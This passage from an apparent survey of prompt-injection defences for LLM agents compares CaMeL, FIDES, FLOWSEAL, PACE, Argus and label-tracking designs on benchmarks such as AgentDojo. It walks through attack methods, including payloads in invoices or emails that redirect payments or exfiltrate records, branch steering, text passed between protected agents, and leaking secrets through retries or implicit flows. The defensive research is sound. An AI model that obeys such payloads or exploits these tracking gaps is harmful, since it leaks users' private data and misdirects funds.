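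The software that applies the permissions should therefore notify the agent when it has withheld something relevant, and the agent's answer should include that warning. The warning can itself disclose a secret, such as the existence of a restricted legal file. A company could instead add a general notice to every answer, stating that it covers only the documents the requester may open. This reveals less, but readers may stop noticing it.

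### Many small reads

The intersection rule applies to one call at a time, so it can allow a long series of reads that together expose far more than any task needs. Suppose a company has 200,000 customer records, and its agent may read 20 of them to answer each question from an employee. If employees with access to all the records ask 500 questions a day, the agent can read 10,000 records a day and the whole database in 20 days. If it keeps notes between questions, one payload could eventually reach most of the database, even though every read was permitted.

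Surapani and colleagues list seven requirements for authorizing agents, one of which is to limit cumulative access. They compared these requirements with ten kinds of security mechanism, and the limit on cumulative access was the only one that no mechanism covered more than partially. None of the systems they reviewed limited the total use of information based on the original task.

*Bounded Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records what an agent has done in a session and refuses calls that would complete a forbidden combination of actions or exceed a budget. Its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system decides on one call at a time. The second assumption matters when agents work in parallel. If an agent has one permitted read left and two read calls arrive together, a program that checks both before counting either will allow both.

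A budget also has to cover the right period. A limit of 1,000 records per session does little if a payload can start new sessions. A limit of 1,000 per day would extend the 20 days in the example to 200, but it would also stop the agent after 50 questions on a normal day, unless most questions needed far fewer than 20 records.

Counting records doesn't measure what they reveal in combination. A few calendar entries and a travel booking might disclose a planned merger, while 1,000 routine delivery notes might disclose almost nothing. A company can forbid the combinations of actions it has thought of, such as reading salary data and then writing to a shared channel, but it has no general way to calculate what an agent could infer from everything it has been allowed to read.

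## Keeping the model that reads documents away from the tools

Permission rules limit the calls a hijacked model can make, but the model still chooses among the calls that remain. If an accounts agent may pay suppliers, a payload in an invoice can make it send a payment nobody intended. Developers can reduce this risk by designing the software so that no model chooses a consequential action after reading untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* requires that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The agent's output must also be safe for whatever program reads it next, so it should contain no links that leak data and no instructions for another agent.

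### Withdrawing the tools before the first read

The simplest arrangement uses only one model, and a program outside it permanently removes the dangerous tools just before the model reads its first untrusted document. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a machine-checked proof that an injection into such an agent can reveal only secrets that the task itself could have revealed. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single tool call, that secrets do not affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

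Removing the tools later is not enough. If an agent reads a hostile email and then a private record before losing its email tool, the payload in the email can make the agent send the record while it still has the tool.

An agent restricted in this way cannot reply to a message or pay an invoice after reading it. The program can restore the tools by starting a fresh session for each document, but only if the new session keeps nothing from the earlier text.

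### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models so that an assistant can still act on a document's contents. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but is never given the text of a document. A quarantined model reads the documents and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

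Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it under a name such as VAR1 and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller inserts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the summary as VAR2 and reports to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2. A payload in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches a model that could send or delete anything.

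Willison allows one exception. The controller can show the privileged model a category chosen by the quarantined model if the quarantined model had to choose from a fixed set and ordinary code confirms that it did. *SPA* (2026) describes a system whose quarantined model must always answer in a fixed structure. The structure can include a value for failure, which the model can return instead of inventing an amount when an invoice does not contain one.

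Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes software more complicated and assistants less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets document text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Users can also undo it by pasting hostile text into their own request. An attacker can still use a corrupted summary to try to persuade its reader to copy private information to the attacker's website.

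### Three patterns applied to a batch of invoices

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month by email, any of which may contain a payload. The company wants an agent to record each invoice, schedule its payment and email the finance manager a total. *Design Patterns* describes six ways to build agents that resist injection, three of which suit this job well.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any invoice. The only email in the plan goes to the finance manager, so a payload cannot add one to an outsider. It can still change the contents of the planned calls. In the paper's example, an assistant plans to read the day's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can rewrite all of the email's text.

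The plan should therefore fix each call's arguments where it can, not just the tools. In the paper's example, an agent has committed only to searching for and moving files, but a payload could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

The map-reduce pattern processes each document in an isolated model call that has no tools and returns a constrained result. A second step combines the results. The paper applies this to an agent that has to find this month's invoices in a set of files and email them to the accounts department. A separate call checks each file and returns yes or no for whether it contains an invoice. A hostile file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice, and its author could have achieved the same by sending a real one. The step that writes the email must not read the text of the matching files, or the payload would reach a model with an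 email tool. File names need the same care because an outsider may have chosen them.

For the 1,000 invoices, each isolated call could return a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount and a due date. Ordinary code would reject anything else and add up the amounts. Separate calls also prevent one invoice from affecting the result for another, as it can when several documents share a prompt. The code can still compare the extracted fields, for example to find two invoices with the same number.

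In the context-minimisation pattern, the software deletes text that later steps do not need. In the paper's example, a car dealer's chatbot turns a customer's request into a database query. The software removes the request before the model writes the quote, so the customer's wording cannot lead the model to offer a discount. In the invoice job, every step after extraction would receive the four fields but not the invoice. Adding a free-text description as a fifth field would weaken this protection, because the description could carry a payload to later steps.

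The system can still produce a report in full sentences. A privileged model can write a template in advance, such as "Supplier X billed Y more than last month", and ordinary code can fill in the values. The paper proposes the same method for comparing job candidates.

### What a hostile invoice can still do

The table compares a fixed plan in which one model reads all the invoices with a design that adds isolated calls and fixed fields.

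| What the attacker attempts | Fixed plan only | Isolated calls and fixed fields |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing the invoices to an outsider | Prevented | Prevented |
| Changing another supplier's amount | Possible | Prevented |
| Adding a false message to the manager's email | Possible | Prevented, though the total may be wrong |
| Inflating the invoice's own amount | Possible | Possible |
| Redirecting the invoice's own payment | Possible | Possible if the account number comes from the invoice |

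A payload might make the isolated model return $9,400 for an invoice whose visible total is $4,900. The code would accept this, because $9,400 is a valid amount. If a dishonest supplier had printed the higher figure instead, an employee checking the page might have noticed it. The company can catch many such errors by comparing each amount with a purchase order. It can also take the bank account from its own supplier records, so no invoice can change where the money goes.

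The effect of a false value also depends on how the code combines the results. If 999 genuine invoices average $500 and a hostile one returns $1,000,000, the average triples to about $1,500, while the median barely changes. A median can't replace a payment total, so the code needs an upper limit on each amount instead. Rejecting amounts above $10,000 would keep the error from each hostile invoice below that figure, but someone would have to process genuine invoices above the limit by hand.

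### How CaMeL checks the arguments of a call

Willison's two-model design prevents a document from choosing which tool runs, but the document can still supply the tool's arguments. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. Even though the privileged model never reads the notes, a payload in them can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there.

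*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, introduced a system called CaMeL to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. It writes the program without seeing any documents.
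2. When the program needs a value from a document, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records which values each new value came from. It attaches tags that show a value's source and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their tags against a security policy.

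The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, although they differ from the unforgeable references that Hardy favoured. In the example, the tag on the address identifies the meeting notes as its source. A policy could allow the email if the address belongs to a known contact and otherwise ask for the user's approval, so an email to the attacker's address would not be sent automatically. If the policy allows emails to every known contact, though, a payload could still replace Bob's address with another colleague's.

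In the invoice job, the policy could require the account number in every payment to come from the supplier records. If a payload made the quarantined model return a valid account number, the policy would still block the payment, because the tag would show that the number came from an invoice.

The quarantined model's task is also easier than the privileged model's, so it can be smaller and cheaper. A company could run it on its own machines, so that the provider of the privileged model never receives the documents.

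### AgentDojo as a test

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark mentioned earlier in connection with Progent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals across four simulated settings. Pairing every task with every attack goal in the same setting gives 949 attacked runs. The main scores are the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. Both matter because a defence that blocked every call would stop all the attacks but also keep the agent from doing its tasks.

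The version of the CaMeL paper that Willison quoted in April 2025 stated that the system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". A revised version followed in June 2025, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the paper as peer-reviewed with a 2026 date. Later tests by other teams support the AgentDojo claim much better on security than on task completion.

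*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded in 629 attacked runs of CaMeL's released code. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent and SecureClaw, the paper's own system, completed 59 each. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test setup, which may have caused it to fail some tasks, and they had an interest in their own system doing well.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against an automated attacker that revises its payloads after seeing which ones succeed, but they left out the office tasks. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, though it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. On GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped all of the benchmark's original attacks but let through 28.0% of the revised ones. Rewording a payload can get it past a filter, but it does not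 change the tag CaMeL uses to record where a value came from.

Security policies may account for much of the lost work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning them on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes. One possible reason is that in 11 of the 16 banking tasks, by Ma and colleagues' classification, the user names the action but leaves a detail such as the payee or the amount to a document. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number legitimately comes from that file. A strict policy on sources cannot distinguish it from an attacker's number, so it blocks both or requires the user to confirm both.

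AgentDojo's scores for work done under attack are flawed because they partly reflect missing information. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the benchmark's payload replaces the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent could complete the task.

The benchmark's attacks also have little effect on the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran five models with and without CaMeL. The table also gives the share of ordinary tasks each model completed on the original benchmark without a defence.

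| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.3% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 22.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so CaMeL had none to prevent. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of general resistance, because some adaptive attacks in a large red-teaming exercise worked on every leading model tested. Flash Lite's low attack success rate may reflect limited ability more than resistance to attacks, since it could complete few tasks of any kind.

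### Passing text between protected agents

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in that experiment all worked the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate the method with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks the first agent to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetches the applicants' details from a database that contains a payload, and a third sends messages.

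The first two agents keep the database text away from their privileged models. But the first agent then puts the summary into its instruction to the third agent. The third agent's privileged model treats the whole instruction as a trusted request, including the part that was handled earlier as data, so it adds an email that sends the applicants' details to an outside address.

To correct this, the researchers split each message between agents into an instruction and separate data, and the receiving agent's privileged model cannot see the data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models. One of the researchers was also an original author of CaMeL. The team ran every test without security policies, so the results show only that documents could not add new actions, not that the arguments of the planned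 actions were safe.

### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's policies depend on accurate tags, and Garby and colleagues describe two ways for secret information to escape them. In the first, a program changes a value only if a condition that depends on a secret holds. If the program skips the change, the unchanged value still reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL does not tag it as secret. The second way is through retries. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that tries again after a failure, and nothing tracks information that passes through the loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

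These flaws are in the implementation and do not undermine the separation of the two models. Garby and colleagues offer an alternative in which machine-checked proofs cover the whole programming language. An agent they built in this language completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL without its policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. They tested it only on the banking tasks, so it may do less well on others.

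### When a document decides the next step

A plan written before the documents are read works only if the planner can anticipate what they will require. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan too early. An agent without CaMeL could see an unexpected result and call another tool, but CaMeL could follow only the paths already in its program. In some cases, one agent could not find data for the requested period and returned data for another period. The program continued because the planner had written it before the substitution.

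Some requests leave it entirely to a document to determine what the agent does, such as asking it to do everything on a to-do list. Ma and colleagues found these the most dangerous tasks for an unprotected agent. On GPT-4o-mini, 87.5% of the attacks on them succeeded, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified everything. A fixed plan can't carry out such a request unless it already allows for whatever the list contains. Only four of the 57 AgentDojo tasks in their study were of this kind, so the benchmark may understate how many tasks CaMeL would fail to complete in an office where such requests are common.

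A planner can prepare for more situations by writing more branches. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used this approach for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without the separation.

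More branches also give an attacker more paths to choose from. In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, false information from a document or screen sends the program down a path meant for another situation. Suppose the invoice program pays overdue invoices immediately and holds the rest for a weekly review. A payload that makes the quarantined model return a due date from last month gets its invoice paid without review, even though the program runs exactly as written. The company could prevent this by sending every payment through the same review or by calculating the due date from the purchase order.

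### Cost and delay

If the instructions in each call take 500 tokens and an average invoice takes 1,500, then processing 1,000 invoices in separate calls uses 2 million input tokens. Putting ten invoices in each call would use 1.55 million, so separate calls cost about 29% more for input. A cheaper quarantined model could save more than that, and the company can run the calls in parallel to limit the delay.

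Preparing CaMeL may take more effort than running it. Its privileged model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so someone has to document the format of everything each tool returns. Someone also has to write the security policies and keep them up to date. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn, a second, more varied benchmark, because it would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. When AgentDyn's developers tested CaMeL on it, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL also completed none of the tasks.

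The invoice job avoids much of this work because, like the nightly ticket job, it never changes. An engineer can write its program without a privileged model and use the quarantined model only to extract the four fields. Invoices that fail a check can go to an employee.

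## Tracking where data came from and who may receive it

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data and checks the labels before the data goes anywhere. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning described this method using a lattice, an ordering of labels in which any two have a least strict label that is at least as strict as both. When software combines two values, it gives the result that label.

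A provenance label for an agent usually has two parts. One records whether an outsider could have written the data, and the other lists the people who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine the two parts separately. A combined value is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and its permitted readers are

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

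so only people who may read both sources may read the result.

### A web page and a payroll record

Suppose Ana, a payroll manager, asks an agent to compare the company's salaries with figures on a public web page and email a summary to Ben, the finance director. Only Ana and Ben may read the payroll record.

| Item | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Payroll record | Trusted | Ana and Ben |
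| Summary of both | Untrusted | Ana and Ben |

The summary is untrusted because the page's author could have influenced it. Only people allowed to read the payroll record may receive the summary, even if the model used only one average salary from that record, because the software cannot determine which parts of the input the model relied on.

Ordinary code can make two checks before the email tool runs. The recipient check passes if every recipient may read the message, and the trust check passes if the model had read nothing untrusted when it proposed the call. If a payload in the page makes the model send the summary to an outsider, the recipient check fails. If the payload makes the model send Ben a false summary, only the trust check fails. But the trust check also fails for the email Ana asked for, because the model had already read the page.

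A company therefore has to decide whether an email needs to pass both checks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example policy for Teams messages that requires a message to pass only one, and asks the user if both fail.

| Proposed email | Recipient check | Trust check | If both must pass | If one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to Ben | Pass | Fail | Refused | Sent |
| Summary to an outsider | Fail | Fail | Refused | Ana decides |
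| Payroll record to an accountant Ana named, with the page unread | Fail | Pass | Refused | Sent |

The looser policy completes Ana's task, but it would also let a payload send Ben a false summary. The policy treats Ana's request as permission to send salaries to anyone she names. Some companies will not want that, since people who are allowed to read a record are not always allowed to share it.

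### How FIDES hides untrusted values

Costa and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES to complete more of these tasks while keeping strict checks. Like CaMeL, it separates a planning model from a quarantined model that has no tools. CaMeL's planner writes a whole program in advance, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time:

1. A tool returns data with labels on its fields.
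2. Ordinary code compares each label with the label of everything the planner has read so far. If a field's label is stricter, the code stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or ask the quarantined model a question about it. The answer goes into a new variable with the combined label.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the policy.

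In Ana's task, the quarantined model writes the summary, and the planner proposes an email to Ben containing a variable that stands for the summary. The planner has read nothing untrusted, so its choice of tool and recipient is trusted even though the message is not. A policy can allow an email with that combination, but the payload can still distort the summary.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a document contains. If a user asks it to schedule any meeting requested by email, it must first check whether there is a request. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record that limit in the label. Such an answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy can let the planner read it and still use the calendar. A second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading the contents.

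The team proved that this kind of label tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which means protected data never passes directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The proof does not cover what an observer could infer from the order or timing of the agent's calls.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provided the security, while hiding untrusted values mainly let the agent finish more of its work. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

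| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 points to 16. Travel was the exception. Its policy let many tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the checks didn't lower the ordinary agent's completion rate, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in FIDES.

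The figure of zero successful attacks depends on how the team counted. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on. The team reviewed such cases by hand and excluded attacks that the policy had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. The labels also fit the test unusually well, because the team marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas a company doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their payloads.

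### A disputed claim about FIDES

Shim, Karim and colleagues wrote in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, so an outsider who confuses the model could get past it. The FIDES paper contradicts this. In its algorithm, the model proposes a tool call, and the loop that runs the tools compares the labels with the policy and stops if the check fails. Microsoft's released version also makes the check in ordinary code before each call, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES, which they considered designed for a different purpose and incompatible with their benchmarks.

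Their experiments do show a weakness in defences that rely on the model to notice when it is making a privacy decision. An outsider asks the agent for what looks like ordinary help, without injecting anything, and the agent discloses someone's private information while helping. Three such attacks obtained between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items against a defence made of detailed written instructions.

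In one of the attacks, the agent corrects a shared list, and its deletions reveal which entries are true even though it never writes anything private. FIDES might be vulnerable to this, because explicit secrecy does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choices. The outcome would depend on whether the company's policy treated a deletion in a shared document as a message to its readers.

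Shim and colleagues' own system, FLOWSEAL, takes labels from existing records such as email senders and document permissions. Code outside the agent's model intercepts every attempt to write or share. If protected data may have influenced a message to an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the message with the protected records and clears or blocks it. In the team's tests, attackers obtained at most 3.3% of the sensitive items, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

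FLOWSEAL's proof of confidentiality holds unless the separate model wrongly clears a message. FLOWSEAL therefore relies on a model for a decision that FIDES can make by comparing labels, but this lets FLOWSEAL release a harmless message from an agent that has read private data. Its threat model excludes prompt injection.

### PACE

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines provenance with permissions for each task. Before a tool call runs, the system builds a graph of where the call's arguments came from and looks for a path from untrusted text or protected data to a harmful effect. It also compares the call's effects with permissions that code derives from the user's authenticated request. These permissions limit the purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration, and nothing the model reads or writes can extend them.

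The team tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. Against the most effective group of AgentDojo attacks, it cut the success rate from 48.0% to zero with a Qwen model, from 99.8% to 5.1% with a DeepSeek model and from 100% to 8.1% with a GPT model. On the full benchmarks that measure task completion, PACE lowered the completion rate by at most three percentage points.

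A further experiment separated the checks. These are the results for its AgentDojo cases with the Qwen model:

| Defence | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Provenance check only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Permission check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Complete system | 0% | 67.2% |

The provenance check alone stopped the attacks, but it also prevented agents from completing most of their tasks, probably because they nearly always read something untrusted before they act. The complete system recovered much of that lost work by adding a permission check that can allow calls the provenance check has blocked. It did less well on the experiment's cases from another benchmark, AgentDyn, where agents completed 66.7% of tasks without a defence and 33.3% with it.

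When PACE restores a call, it can no longer guarantee that no path leads from untrusted text to a harmful effect. Li and colleagues proved that guarantee for a stricter version of PACE but ran all their experiments on the version that restores calls, so their task-completion figures don't apply to the version with the strongest proof.

Li and colleagues also tested FIDES on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use the web. With the GPT model, attacks succeeded 23.8% of the time with FIDES and 4.8% without any defence. The labels or policies may not have suited the benchmark, and the team had an interest in its own system outperforming FIDES. Still, the result suggests that the AgentDojo figures may not carry over to a new setting.

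### Following data through the operating system

Checks on tool calls can miss what happens inside a tool. If an agent can run commands, one command might copy a password into an archive and another might upload the archive. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that tracks such steps in the Linux kernel. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file or make a network connection, however the model worded its command.

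When a program started by the agent reads a sensitive file, Argus marks the program. The mark spreads to any file that program then opens for writing, and to any program that reads the marked file. A marked program may send data only to destinations that Argus derives from what the user typed, not from retrieved text. If the program tries to connect anywhere else, even to a destination on the company's allowlist, Argus pauses it while a separate language model decides whether to allow the connection. If the model refuses, Argus ends the program and any programs it started but leaves the agent running so it can try another way to finish its task.

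The team built its own benchmark, with 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones. Across four models, Argus stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks, averaging 74.1%, and the agents kept 96.8–98.4% of their task performance. Argus misses about a quarter of attacks on average, which is too many for it to be the only protection for a company's passwords. It also does not cover attacks that use only permitted operations, such as putting false figures in a file the user asked the agent to edit.

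Argus's marks spread quickly. If a command returns a secret to the agent, the agent and every later command it runs in the session carry the mark. Argus is most useful where an agent needs both a command line and a network connection. The isolated worker described earlier has no network connection, so it doesn't need Argus.

### Labels that spread until little is allowed

Combining values can only make a label stricter, so an agent that keeps reading gradually loses permission to act. If each document in a collection has a 10% chance of being closed to a colleague, independently of the others, the chance that the colleague may read a summary of 20 documents is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Trust labels combine in the same way, so a single hostile ticket makes the nightly summary of all 10,000 tickets untrusted. In Microsoft's released version of FIDES, once an untrusted item enters the model's context,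 everything that follows in that run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the item.

One possible remedy is to drop the labels of inputs that had no effect on the output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, to estimate which inputs those are. In the paper's main evaluation, which covered model calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output.

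If the same share applied to the 20 documents, even a perfect tracker would raise the colleague's chance of being allowed to read the summary only from 12% to about 16%, because most of the inputs influence the output and their labels would remain.

In a test on an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the trust policy. It can be set to miss about 1% of real influences, but the Sightline paper also proves that a faint attention signal does not rule out that an input had influence. The 1% is an average for calls like those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can write text unlike anything in those calls. Sightline may be acceptable for reducing unnecessary approval requests, but it is a weak basis for releasing salary data.

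Giving the agent a fresh context for each customer's documents is more dependable, because one customer's labels then cannot restrict its work for the next. A report that compares all the customers still needs the combined label.

### Who may relax a label

A system has to relax some labels, or a payroll department could never publish an average salary. A company can let the user authorise a release, as in Microsoft's policy for Teams. Microsoft also suggests showing the user who would gain access.

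A company can also relax labels automatically for answers that carry little information, such as FIDES's yes-or-no answers. But a 16-digit account number contains just over 53 bits, so 54 yes-or-no answers could reveal all of it. A policy that releases such answers must therefore limit their number as well as their size.

Costa and colleagues mention that a system could also mark a document as trusted once an injection classifier has cleared it. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, because a payload that gets past the classifier is then trusted as much as the user's own request.

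Labeling data correctly when it first enters the system matters just as much. Tracking systems usually label whatever the user enters as trusted, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), so text pasted from a stranger's email gets the wrong label.

### Labels lost between systems

A label protects data only while the software handling the data recognises the label. Microsoft sends labels between agents and tools in the metadata fields of MCP, which older programs ignore. It worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server, which marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. This rule is coarse, since the server would mark a customer's bug report as trusted if an employee copied it into a private repository. GitHub's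 command-line agent has experimental support for the labels but checks only selected tools.

Missing labels are a greater risk. If a developer forgets to label a tool, Microsoft's released version of FIDES treats the tool's data as trusted and public. If that tool reads support tickets, strangers' text passes the trust check and customers' details pass the recipient check. Microsoft describes the feature as experimental and has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. That change would block more legitimate work at first, but developers would notice the missing labels.

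Labels also have to stay with the data when it is stored. In the earlier example, Monday's job saved a summary containing a payload, and Friday's job read it as internal text. If Monday's job had saved the label in a column beside the summary, Friday's job could have treated the summary as untrusted. Trusted code has to write that column, because a hijacked model with write access could mark its own output as trusted. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent records found few systems that reported protecting such records against tampering.

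A stored list of readers can go out of date, like the copied permissions in a search index, or be incomplete from the start. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. A list that omits a permitted reader causes an unnecessary refusal.

### Influence without copying

Suppose an agent sends Ben a routine reminder only when someone's salary exceeds $200,000. The reminder contains no payroll data, but anyone who knows the rule and sees the reminder learns that the salary is above $200,000. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

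A stricter property called noninterference rules out implicit flows by requiring that nothing an observer sees depends on secret data. Costa and colleagues consider it impractical for agents, because an agent that had read anything confidential could then hardly use any tool whose effects an outsider might see. PACE does not provide noninterference either. Its search for protected values finds copies in several encodings, but misses values that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

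Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from content that merely influenced it. For example, a payload may persuade an agent to reject a supplier, and the agent may then cite only genuine invoices as its reasons. An audit of the cited sources would find nothing wrong, so the log also has to include everything the model read before it decided.

### Proofs about what an injection adds

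*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* sets a less strict standard than noninterference by counting only the leaks an injection adds. It compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can learn from it only what the reference agent could also have revealed.

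For example, a user may authorise an agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Noninterference forbids this, because the reply depends on private data. Under relative security, a payload that obtains the calendar causes no leak, because the attacker could have got it with an ordinary meeting request. If the payload also makes the agent send a password-reset code, that is a leak, because no meeting request would have produced the code.

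The researchers used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to determine whether 25 small example agents are secure. In one, a user's approval covers the next email whatever its contents, so a payload can make the agent send private data under that approval. In another, the approval covers only the exact text the user approved. That agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of its messages, but one who also sees when each message arrives may still learn whether a private value matches the approved text. Both results support tying an approval to the exact action, as Kodathala and colleagues recommended.

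These proofs cover simplified designs, so a finished product could still contain programming errors. They assume the agent commits to a fixed plan before reading anything untrusted, which excludes agents that choose each call as they go. They also exclude tools whose replies depend on the agent's request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

The definition covers only leaks. It does not cover an injected payment or deletion that reveals nothing, and a system that blocks every call satisfies it.

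### Tests against attackers who adapt

Narisetty and colleagues tested whether checks outside the model hold up better than filters against attackers who revise their payloads. They ran Progent, the system of tool-call rules described earlier, with a small open model on three of AgentDojo's settings, and repeated the study three times.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attacks | Progent, adaptive attacks |
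|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up, but the test was mild. The adaptive attacks did worse on average than the standard ones, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The office setting can't show whether Progent helps, because no attack succeeded there even without it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for a company that is building security tools of this kind.

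In a small adaptive search with one model, Li and colleagues reached 21 of 30 targets without a defence and none with PACE. With so few targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%. Ma and colleagues' adaptive tests of CaMeL, described in the previous section, also favoured checks outside the model over filters.

All 30 targets in the PACE search required something the user had not authorised. Narisetty and colleagues likewise left for later work any attack that uses only the calls a task already permits. Permission checks are least able to stop this kind of attack.
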